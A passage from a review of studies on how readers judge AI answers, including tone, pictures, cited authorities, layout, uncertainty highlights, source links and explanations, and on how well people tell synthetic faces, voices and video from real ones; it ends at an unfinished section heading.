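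Tone had a stronger effect on belief here than in the moral-reasoning experiment. Participants were much more confident in answers that opened with "I am sure" than in those that opened with "I am somewhat sure". One likely reason is that most people have their own view on whether an act is acceptable, but few know the answer to a professional exam question. The phrases also differ in that "I am sure that the answer is A" is a claim about the answer, whereas "clearly" in the middle of an argument is easy to miss.

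### Pictures beside a claim

People were more likely to believe that macadamias and peaches belong to the same family when the claim appeared beside a photograph of macadamia nuts, although the photograph gave no evidence for it. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, by Newman, Garry and colleagues, reports eight experiments on this effect, mostly using trivia claims that people get right about half the time. Participants had to judge quickly whether each claim was true. The wording of a claim never changed, and in the first three experiments it appeared equally often with a related photo, an unrelated photo (a rubbish bin, for the macadamias) and no photo.

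In those three experiments, with 628 participants in total, a related photo moved the criterion towards "true" by 0.16. For someone who cannot tell the true claims from the false ones, that would raise the share of "true" answers from 50% to about 56%. The photos had no consistent effect on sensitivity, so they made people more inclined to believe both true and false claims.

The effect depended on what else a person saw. The table gives the shift towards "true" compared with claims that had no photo.

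| What each participant saw | Related photo | Unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with related photos, unrelated photos and no photo | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Claims with no photo and claims with one kind of photo | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Only one kind of claim throughout | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Neither shift in the bottom row differs significantly from zero, although 602 people took part in those two experiments. Newman and colleagues suggest that processing fluency is responsible, because a related photo makes a claim easier to process than the reader expects. If every claim has a photo, none feels unusually easy to process. People may also search the picture for support for the claim. One person who thought aloud during a pilot test accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts look a bit like peaches.

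If AI answers work the same way, a picture would raise belief most when some claims have one and others don't. The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013) describes a study by Fenn and colleagues in which the effect lasted up to two days. But not every kind of picture has proved persuasive. According to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, a well-known study found that brain images made the reasoning in neuroscience articles seem better, while a large replication found little or no such effect.

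Image generators can also produce a picture of the event that a false claim describes. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-made pictures and 20 true headlines with real photographs. Participants rated how realistic each picture was and how much evidence it gave for the headline, and later rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence.

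These figures don't show how much belief the pictures added, because the experiment had no false headlines without pictures. The researchers also wrote the false headlines to fit the pictures, so an ordinary scene may both look realistic and lead to a believable headline. The two ratings would then rise together even if the picture persuaded nobody.

Paying attention to the pictures may help people tell true headlines from false ones. A separate group of 150 people, who rated the headlines without first assessing the pictures, believed the false ones slightly more (4.41 compared with 4.14) and the true ones almost equally. The gap between true and false was therefore 0.67 points for people who had assessed the pictures and 0.37 for those who hadn't. However, the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and those who had assessed the pictures had already seen every headline once, so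 something other than the closer look could explain this small difference.

### Authorities without links

"According to the agency's official notice, applications close on Friday" sounds better supported than "applications close on Friday", but it gives the reader nothing more to check unless the answer includes the notice or a link to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) measured how often this happens in real conversations. The study analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations collected.

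In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of the answers in those pairs, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Including other links and stored sources raised the 1.33% to only 1.46%. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address (correlation 0.03).

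Both figures are uncertain. The researchers identified appeals to an authority with a program that matched phrases, and in a small manual check only about two thirds of its matches were real appeals. Correcting for this lowers the 31.9% figure to about 21%, not counting any appeals the program missed. The figure for links may be too low, because a link counted only if it appeared in the saved conversation. Perplexity, a search service that normally displays its sources, had web addresses in only 0.5% of its answers, so the saved conversations probably leave out some of what users saw.

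A language model classified the message each user sent after an answer. In 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs of answer and reply, the user checked the answer, for instance by asking for a source, or challenged it with an objection or a correction. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it. The rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such pairs, users questioned at least 71% of answers.

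Users were more likely to check or challenge an answer if it appealed to an authority or included web addresses. Nobody varied the answers experimentally, so this doesn't show that mentioning an authority makes readers more careful. People who ask about disputed or important matters may receive more answers that mention research, and may be readier to question them. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the opening topic, the model, the length of the answer and its place in the conversation, but not for how much was at stake or whether the answer was correct. To measure the effect of the wording itself, researchers would have to show people the same claims, some true and some false, with and without "according to the official notice".

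The 28.7% figure is not the share of answers that people verified or the share of errors they caught. A reply also doesn't show whether a check succeeded. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the same system and may accept the same mistake twice. A user who objects may be replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. The records contain no clicks or outside searches, so a user who looks a claim up elsewhere, finds that it is false and moves on to another question counts as having accepted it. The analysis excludes answers that nobody replied to.

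### When layout exposes a mistake

Good organisation can make an answer look more reliable than it is. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite earlier research in which people trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not the facts were right. They also surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false statements in ChatGPT's answers. Of those who remembered encountering one, 58% said they noticed it because the content was poor, for example because the answer was inconsistent or defied common sense. The survey could count only errors that people noticed, so it may have missed false figures in orderly, sensible-sounding answers.

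Layout can also make a mistake easier to find. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to review an AI's analyses of a television company's sales data. The AI wrote and ran code, but participants saw only a plain-language account of its methods and results. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, had them restate its methods in their own words, and offered a bonus to the best performers.

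In the first survey, ten people read the accounts as ordinary paragraphs. No flaw was noticed by all ten, and some serious flaws went entirely unnoticed. For the second survey, the researchers split the accounts into labelled steps because they thought readers overlook decisions buried in a paragraph. Eighteen new participants each reviewed four of these accounts and four that also listed two alternatives for every step.

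The clearest improvement came in a task about pricing. Participants knew that the AI was supposed to find out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. It had tested only $1,000. Five of the ten people who read paragraphs noticed this, compared with eight of the nine who saw separate steps. With numbers this small, a difference at least as large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The second survey also used newly generated answers, so more than the layout changed. When the steps came with alternatives, only four of nine people noticed the flaw, perhaps because the extra technical text distracted them.

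This treatment suited the pricing mistake because readers needed no expertise to find it. Once the choice of $1,000 had its own step, a reader could compare it with the range in the request. Contradictions in the moral-reasoning experiment were also relatively easy to catch because readers could see both conflicting statements.

Separate steps help less when the reader doesn't understand what a step means. In another task, the AI chose between two ways of predicting sales and reported that the better one had a mean squared error of about 134 million. A heading makes this number easier to find, but a marketing manager still can't judge from it whether the predictions are any good. The square root, about 11,600, is in the same units as the sales, so a manager could compare it with a typical week's sales. Several participants asked for charts and concrete results in place of statistical terms.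 One chief marketing officer complained that readers were "just supposed to trust the results".

The alternatives were meant to help people with technical choices, but many were as technical as the choices. People who saw the alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, though these flaws had little to do with the alternatives they saw. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing alternatives may have prompted people to think harder in general, and treat this as early evidence.

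A neat sequence of steps can be most misleading when a step is missing, because the steps shown look complete. In the first survey, nobody named the factors that the AI should have added to its sales data, and most participants didn't notice that it had failed to consider holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales. They worked in marketing, so they almost certainly knew that holidays affect sales. In the second survey, participants described the AI's methods more fully, but often followed the AI's own outline. A reader who does that will check each step the AI took without asking what it left out.

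Giving readers a list of what a sound analysis should contain might help, because they could compare the answer with something other than its own outline. Park and colleagues found that similar guidance helped AI reviewers. The reviewers caught 31% of missing steps when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, but 79% when the instructions described the kinds of fault to look for, with no increase in false alarms. Asking specifically about missing steps raised this to 90%, but the reviewers then also flagged half of the faultless explanations. Neither team tested such a list with human readers.

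## Uncertainty marks, sources and explanations added to help users check

Designers also add features to help readers find mistakes in an answer. An interface can colour the words for which a language model's uncertainty was highest, link to a web page that is supposed to support a claim, show the relevant passage of a document, or give an AI-generated explanation of why the answer is right. These aids work only if the reader checks the doubtful parts. In several experiments, people instead became more willing to accept the answer, whether or not it was right.

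### How a probability becomes a mark

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into colours for an experiment on medical questions. They left out punctuation, averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in each word, and calculated:

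word uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log-probability)

Suppose the model splits "uncertainty" into "un", "certain" and "ty" and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.34, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 0.29. The interface put a red background behind each word, darker for higher uncertainty. Users could point at a word to see its uncertainty, or set a threshold so that only the more uncertain words stood out.

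The researchers also built two coarser displays. For the first, they asked the model to state a percentage for its whole answer, which the interface showed as a red bar. For the second, which they call the relation level, the model divided its answer into a central claim and several arguments for or against it, with a percentage for each, and users saw a diagram of boxes joined by lines.

A system can also answer the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

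None of these numbers directly measures whether a statement is true. A word can get a low probability just because the model could have used a synonym, such as "about" instead of "roughly". *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) confirms that uncertainty about tokens doesn't always match correctness. Counting how often a model's answers agree fails when the model repeats the same false claim every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring stretches of text, warns that uncertainty based on agreement is lowest for these errors. When models state their own confidence as a percentage, it is often too high.

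### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 US adults, nearly all with a university degree and none in a medical job, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with a prepared answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and four of the eight answers were wrong. The participants were in four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty marks, and the other three each saw one of the displays. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

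| Display | Final answers that matched the AI's | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Relations | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

Compared with no marks, colouring the words significantly raised agreement with the AI, and the two coarser displays significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers. No display significantly changed accuracy.

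With coloured words, people accepted 88% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones, compared with 82% and 47% without marks. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.0 in both groups, while c rises from about 0.4 to 0.7. The colours made people more inclined to accept an answer, but no better at telling right from wrong. The paper also gives a slightly different set of percentages, which leads to the same conclusion. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on individual words reassure people about the whole answer. They didn't test this explanation, though it would make sense if most of the words were pale.

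The relation display reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain, because the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers among people who saw the display are both well below 31.8%. The researchers think people treated the diagram as a check in itself. One participant said there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information.

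This group checked less but was no less accurate, perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking rarely helped. One participant reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right. People in all four groups were wrong about a third of the time, so those who saw the coarser displays were probably right to be less confident.

The displays differed in format and in the source of their uncertainty estimates, as well as in how finely they divided the answer. The colours came from token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram showed percentages that the model had generated as text. The researchers argue that real systems differ in the same way, but the drop in checking could still be due to the diagram rather than the level of detail. They also didn't select answers whose marks pointed to the actual mistakes, so more accurate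 marks might have had a different effect.

### Why users may ignore marks or trust what is unmarked

If an interface marks 60% of the wrong words in an answer and 20% of the correct ones, its d′ is about 1.1, close to that of the teaching experts who reviewed EduPanel's scores.

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Correct words | 39 | 156 | 195 |
| Total | 42 | 158 | 200 |

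Only 3 of the 42 marks, or 1 in 14, fall on actual errors. A user who looks up every marked word will usually find nothing wrong, and so has good reason to stop looking. The marks also do little to narrow the search. If they fall independently and sentences are 20 words long, about 99% of sentences without errors will still have at least one mark. Some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants called the coloured words "visual noise", though others found that they showed where to check.

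Users can also go wrong by trusting whatever is unmarked. About 1.3% of the unmarked words are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the words in the whole answer, so the unmarked text is safer, but a user who checks only the marked words will miss two of the five errors. *SpanUQ* warns that people may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text, and advises designers to avoid anything that suggests this. Colouring the unmarked text green, for example, would make the problem worse.

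A stricter threshold produces fewer false marks but misses more errors. With the same sensitivity, marking only 5% of the correct words would leave about 10 false marks, but the interface would catch only one or two of the five errors. As with reviewers' flags, the share of marks that are right falls as errors become rarer, so more accurate language models would make the marks even harder to take seriously.

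Better marks might not solve this. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 42 professional editors corrected machine translations with several kinds of highlighting for likely errors. Human-made and automatic highlights differed only modestly, and the highlights' usefulness depended heavily on the subject, the language and how fast the editor worked. Professional translators can at least judge a marked phrase themselves, while someone reading about an unfamiliar drug has to look it up.

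Marking something other than the model's uncertainty may help. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the parts of a program that were likely to need editing helped programmers finish sooner. It also cites a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

A mark also leaves readers to work out much for themselves. *U-Lens* (2026) describes three stages in dealing with a doubtful passage: interpreting the doubt, evaluating it and deciding what to do. A red word with a number attached shows that the model was uncertain, but not why, or where the reader could find the right answer.

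### Phrases, labels and percentages

An interface can also express uncertainty in words. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. Those who saw expressions of uncertainty relied less on the AI's wrong answers and gave more accurate answers themselves. First-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." worked better than an impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty.

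The exact phrase can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "pretty sure", "fairly sure" and "quite sure" to very different degrees, although a designer could reasonably choose any of them to express an 80% probability. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be due to chance, but the larger gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" probably isn't. People relied on "I'm not sure" only 4% of the time, so hedging this way would lead them to reject most of the correct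 answers that came with it.

People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though percentages look more exact. Warren and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Meta interviewed eight chatbot users about mock-ups that showed the AI's confidence. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, which would give a reader little reason to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

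In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by the same team, 81% had come across inaccurate answers in the previous month, and about 96% said they verified answers at least sometimes. They mostly searched online or looked at the AI's sources. Asking the AI about its confidence was one of the least common methods.

The team then tested these indicators on 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high- or low-confidence label, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator. The researchers put high and low confidence on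 right and wrong answers alike, so people could not use the indicators to tell which answers were right.

Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Their ratings were also 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones. An arbitrary confidence indicator therefore affected belief as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. The type of indicator made little difference. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels, but answers with percentages received the lowest initial trust in the experiment. Answers with source icons received slightly more, although participants saw only screenshots and could not open the sources.

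Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. On a five-point scale, trust rose by about 0.5 if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 if it was wrong. It also fell further on average among people who had seen high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should err on the side of low confidence. But people who had seen high confidence may have lost more trust partly because they started with more.

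### Links to sources

Unlike these marks, a link gives the reader evidence from outside the model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared links with explanations, meaning details that support the answer. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

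| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people had no help, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but people who had links and no explanation still agreed with more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

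Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked links on all four questions that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking increased the time spent on a question from about one minute to two. People chose whether to click, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways.

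After clicking a link, readers still have to find the relevant passage and work out whether it contradicts the answer, and the low success rate shows how much work this is. Links also made people more confident, even when the AI was wrong. On those questions, when no explanation was given, links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most of those answers were still wrong. Some participants said that just seeing sources made an answer more credible.

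Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment it was right half the time, and people answered correctly 52.6% of the time with links alone and 51.5% with both. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, the figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%. With the explanation, people would accept more of the right answers but catch fewer of the wrong ones. A designer who cares mainly about rare, serious mistakes might prefer links alone, even though overall accuracy would be lower.

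Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave readers a way to spot the mistake. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so readers could find the error by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph. People still agreed with 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally and in only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference.

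### The whole document, a few passages or an explanation

Showing the evidence beside the answer means the reader doesn't have to open a link and search the page. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this on 162 US adults, who checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong.

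One group had the full article as a searchable PDF. A second group saw three paragraphs from it, which BM25, a standard search formula, had selected because they shared words with the question and the AI's answer. A third saw an explanation by an AI that had read the article.

| | Full document | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
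| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two calculated rows follow from the accuracy, the acceptance rate and the 30% share of wrong answers. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they differed greatly in how many wrong answers they caught. People with the explanation missed about 60% of the wrong answers, but made up for most of this by accepting nearly all of the right ones.

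In signal detection terms, d′ was about 1.8 to 2.0 in all three groups, but c was about 0.1 with the paragraphs, 0.3 with the full document and 1.2 with the explanation. These rough values suggest that the explanation mainly made people more inclined to accept answers, as the coloured words did in the medical experiment. Participants who saw the explanation trusted it no more than the other groups trusted the document or the paragraphs, but they placed more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

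The explanation was a poor check. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the same model that wrote the answers to justify each one. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. An AI told to look for faults, or to argue both for and against the answer, might have helped people catch more errors. The result is still relevant to everyday use, because many chatbots follow an answer with reasons for believing it.

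The three paragraphs saved time, but people who saw them rejected more right answers than people with the full document, possibly because the paragraphs didn't always contain the evidence. The type of aid made no significant difference to accuracy on short facts such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full document were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation, and people with the paragraphs were in between. A reader can confirm a location from one sentence but may need the whole article to see whether a list of threats is complete.

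These results show what people do with evidence after looking at it. The researchers excluded articles for which a participant hadn't opened the document, or had opened the paragraphs or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. If most users ignore the evidence, as most of Kim and colleagues' participants ignored the links, the benefit in everyday use will be smaller.

### Evidence without a verdict

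An AI can search for evidence without telling the user what to conclude. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by its Gemini model. They built a fact-checking AI that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached the most common verdict.

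The researchers used this confidence to decide which sentences people should check. Overall, the AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The confidence score helped even if the raters never saw it, because people checked only the sentences that they judged more accurately than the AI.

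The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. Raters who saw its explanations, verdicts and confidence relied on it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the aids that pushed them towards a conclusion made them less accurate. Most of the other experiments tested people in a single short session, so they can't show whether their aids would also stop working with practice. A company with regular reviewers would need to keep comparing their accuracy with and without the aid, on answers it already knows to be right or wrong.

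## Telling synthetic images, voices and video from real ones

People couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones, but a tweet contains few clues. Pictures, voices and videos offer more, such as skin, breathing and movement, which a generator can get wrong. Generators improve quickly, so differences between a 2022 study of voices and a 2026 study of video may mostly reflect better technology. Studies that test several media at once allow a fairer comparison.

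### Several channels in one study

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the US, Germany and China between June and September 2022. Each person rated about 30 faces, voices or news articles, half of them synthetic, without knowing the proportion. The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, the voices from Tacotron 2 and the articles from GPT-3, all of which the researchers considered state of the art.

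| Correctly classified | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faces | 74% | 71% | 61% |
| Synthetic faces | 22% | 21% | 39% |
| Real voices | 74% | 77% | 58% |
| Synthetic voices | 28% | 41% | 45% |
| Real articles | 73% | 68% | 68% |
| Synthetic articles | 30% | 41% | 37% |

Participants mostly answered "human", whatever they saw or heard, so they scored high on real items and low on synthetic ones. Their overall accuracy was between 46% and 59%. Americans and Germans accepted synthetic faces slightly more often than real ones. The people who assembled the collection of synthetic faces had left out pictures with obvious faults, as a forger would. Accuracy was highest for German voices, at 59%, and Frank and colleagues suspect this is because the German speech software sounded more robotic.

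*As Good As A Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested video as well as images and audio. In a survey that resembled a social media feed, 1,276 people classified items as real or synthetic. The generators date from March 2024 or earlier, since the first version of the paper appeared that month. Accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. Overall, participants recognised 64.6% of the real items and 38.8% of the synthetic ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.1 and a c of about 0.3, which means that participants could barely tell real items from synthetic ones and tended to answer "real".

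Thirty of the clips appeared with sound in one version of the survey and without it in another. Accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. Participants recognised 49% of the clips in which both picture and sound were synthetic, but only 43.4% of those with a synthetic picture and a genuine soundtrack. Fully synthetic clips have more places where something can look or sound wrong.

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, presented the same speeches in different formats in five experiments with 2,215 participants. Half the speeches were real ones by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. For the other half, voice actors read invented words, and software changed the lip movements in existing footage of the two men to match. In the first experiment, accuracy was 57% for transcripts, 64% for silent video,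 81% for audio and 86% for video with sound. Participants correctly identified 85% of the real videos with sound and 87% of the fake ones.

Better synthetic voices made fakes harder to detect. In the second experiment, participants caught 83% of the fake videos voiced by actors and 72% of those voiced by speech software from 2023. The third experiment used only software voices for its fakes. Accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 65% for audio and 74% for video with sound, so audio had lost most of its advantage over transcripts.

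These scores are far higher than those in Cooke and colleagues' study, even for the software voices. One likely reason is that most people know how Biden and Trump talk. The fakes also altered only the voice and mouth, so there was a fixed place to look. In the first experiment, participants also knew that half of the speeches were fake and learned after each one whether it was real. In both studies, video was easier to judge with its sound on, which matters because many social media apps play videos muted.

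Real footage can also make a false voice more believable. In Groh and colleagues' fourth experiment, 206 people heard real speeches in the voice of either a president or an actor, with or without the real footage, and judged who was speaking. They answered "actor" 55% of the time when they only listened and 45% of the time when they also saw the footage. Their ability to tell the voices apart (d′) was about 1.7 in both cases, so the footage made them more willing to accept either voice as genuine.

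### Images

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) analysed about 287,000 answers from Microsoft's online game "Real or Not Quiz". The more than 12,500 players were right 62% of the time, close to the higher of two earlier study averages, 49% and 61%, cited in *Human vs. AI* (2024). People who choose to play such a game may be more interested in the subject than most.

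The players did best with portraits and worst with natural and urban landscapes. Cooke and colleagues found the opposite, with 46.6% accuracy for faces and 54.7% for landscapes. They suggest that people take in a face as a whole and so overlook small faults, but this can't explain why the players did best with portraits. The choice of generators and pictures probably affects accuracy more than whether the pictures show faces or landscapes.

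A low score for landscapes may mean that people mistake real landscapes for synthetic ones, rather than that the synthetic ones are convincing. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), participants recognised only about 48% of the real nature footage as real. The 62% from the Microsoft game combines real and synthetic images, so it can't show which mistake was more common.

How well people detect synthetic images also depends on the age of the generator. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of landscapes, buildings and interiors by Högemann and colleagues, in which detection rates were substantially lower for images from more advanced models.

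### Cloned voices

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had paid someone $150 to make the recording with software from ElevenLabs, which sells instant voice cloning. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the same company's software to clone the voices of 220 people for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*.

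One group of 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or cloned. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 with little bias towards either answer. A second group of 304 heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs that matched a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% of the pairs from one real person and 11% of the pairs from two similar-sounding people.

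The second task is closer to answering the phone, when people usually wonder who is calling rather than whether the caller is a machine. A cloned voice may sound slightly unnatural and still pass for the person it copies.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners could hardly tell ElevenLabs voice clones from real voices. Fifty people in the UK labelled 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones as human, and their average sensitivity (d′) of 0.10 did not differ significantly from zero. Another fifty heard generic AI voices, which ElevenLabs software generated to fit a given age, gender and accent without copying a particular person. They labelled 41% of these and 81% of the real voices as human.

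Differences in the recordings may explain why Barrington and colleagues' listeners did better with clones. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud, and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both real and synthetic voices. Barrington and colleagues included spontaneous speech and clips of up to 53 seconds, and found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. A forger can also edit a recording, but a scammer who wants to have a conversation with the victim has less control over length and script.

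### Video from current generators

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, collected 271 real clips of people speaking in public and made matching synthetic clips with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound and labelled each one real or fake. They correctly labelled 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the synthetic ones.

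Participants called 52.6% of the synthetic clips fake, and 24.0% of the real ones. People who couldn't tell the two kinds apart would call both fake equally often, so the right baseline for the 52.6% is 24.0%. The paper uses 50% instead and describes the result as barely above chance. The two rates give a d′ (sensitivity) of about 0.8 and a c (bias) of about 0.3, meaning that participants leaned towards answering "real". With equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, they would be right 64% of the time.

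The new synthetic clips were still much harder to spot than those in two other collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, which consist largely of altered or animated faces. The same participants caught 74.5% of the fakes from CelebDF++ and 69.8% of those from DeepSpeak v2. They were about as accurate on the real clips from all three collections, so their lower accuracy on the new collection came from its synthetic clips.

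Detection also varied widely between generators. Participants caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 had made from the first frame of a real video. They called real clips fake almost as often as they did these LTX clips, so they could not tell the two apart. The LTX clips started from a real image and lasted only five seconds, which left little time for errors to appear.

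In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, 87 people judged 36 silent clips of nature, films and historical scenes, and an earlier version of LTX was the easiest to spot. They caught 79% of the clips in which LTX had animated a still picture, 49% of those in which Wan VACE had extended a real video beyond its edges, and 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They recognised 64% of the real clips. The two studies used different subjects, but someone who had learned from this one that animated stills look wrong would have done badly in the other.

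Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues answered "AI" for about 57% of the synthetic clips and 36% of the real ones, slightly less than half overall. These averages don't support the paper's claim that people were also biased towards assuming that videos are synthetic. Only the responses to real nature footage fit that claim.

It isn't clear whether output from commercial generators is harder to spot than output from open-source ones, which anyone can download. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers labelled clips "real", "uncertain" or "generated". On average, they labelled 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as generated, compared with 52.9% of those from closed ones. Shykula and colleagues found the opposite, with averages of about 41% for open-source generators and 64% for commercial ones.

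### People compared with machine detectors

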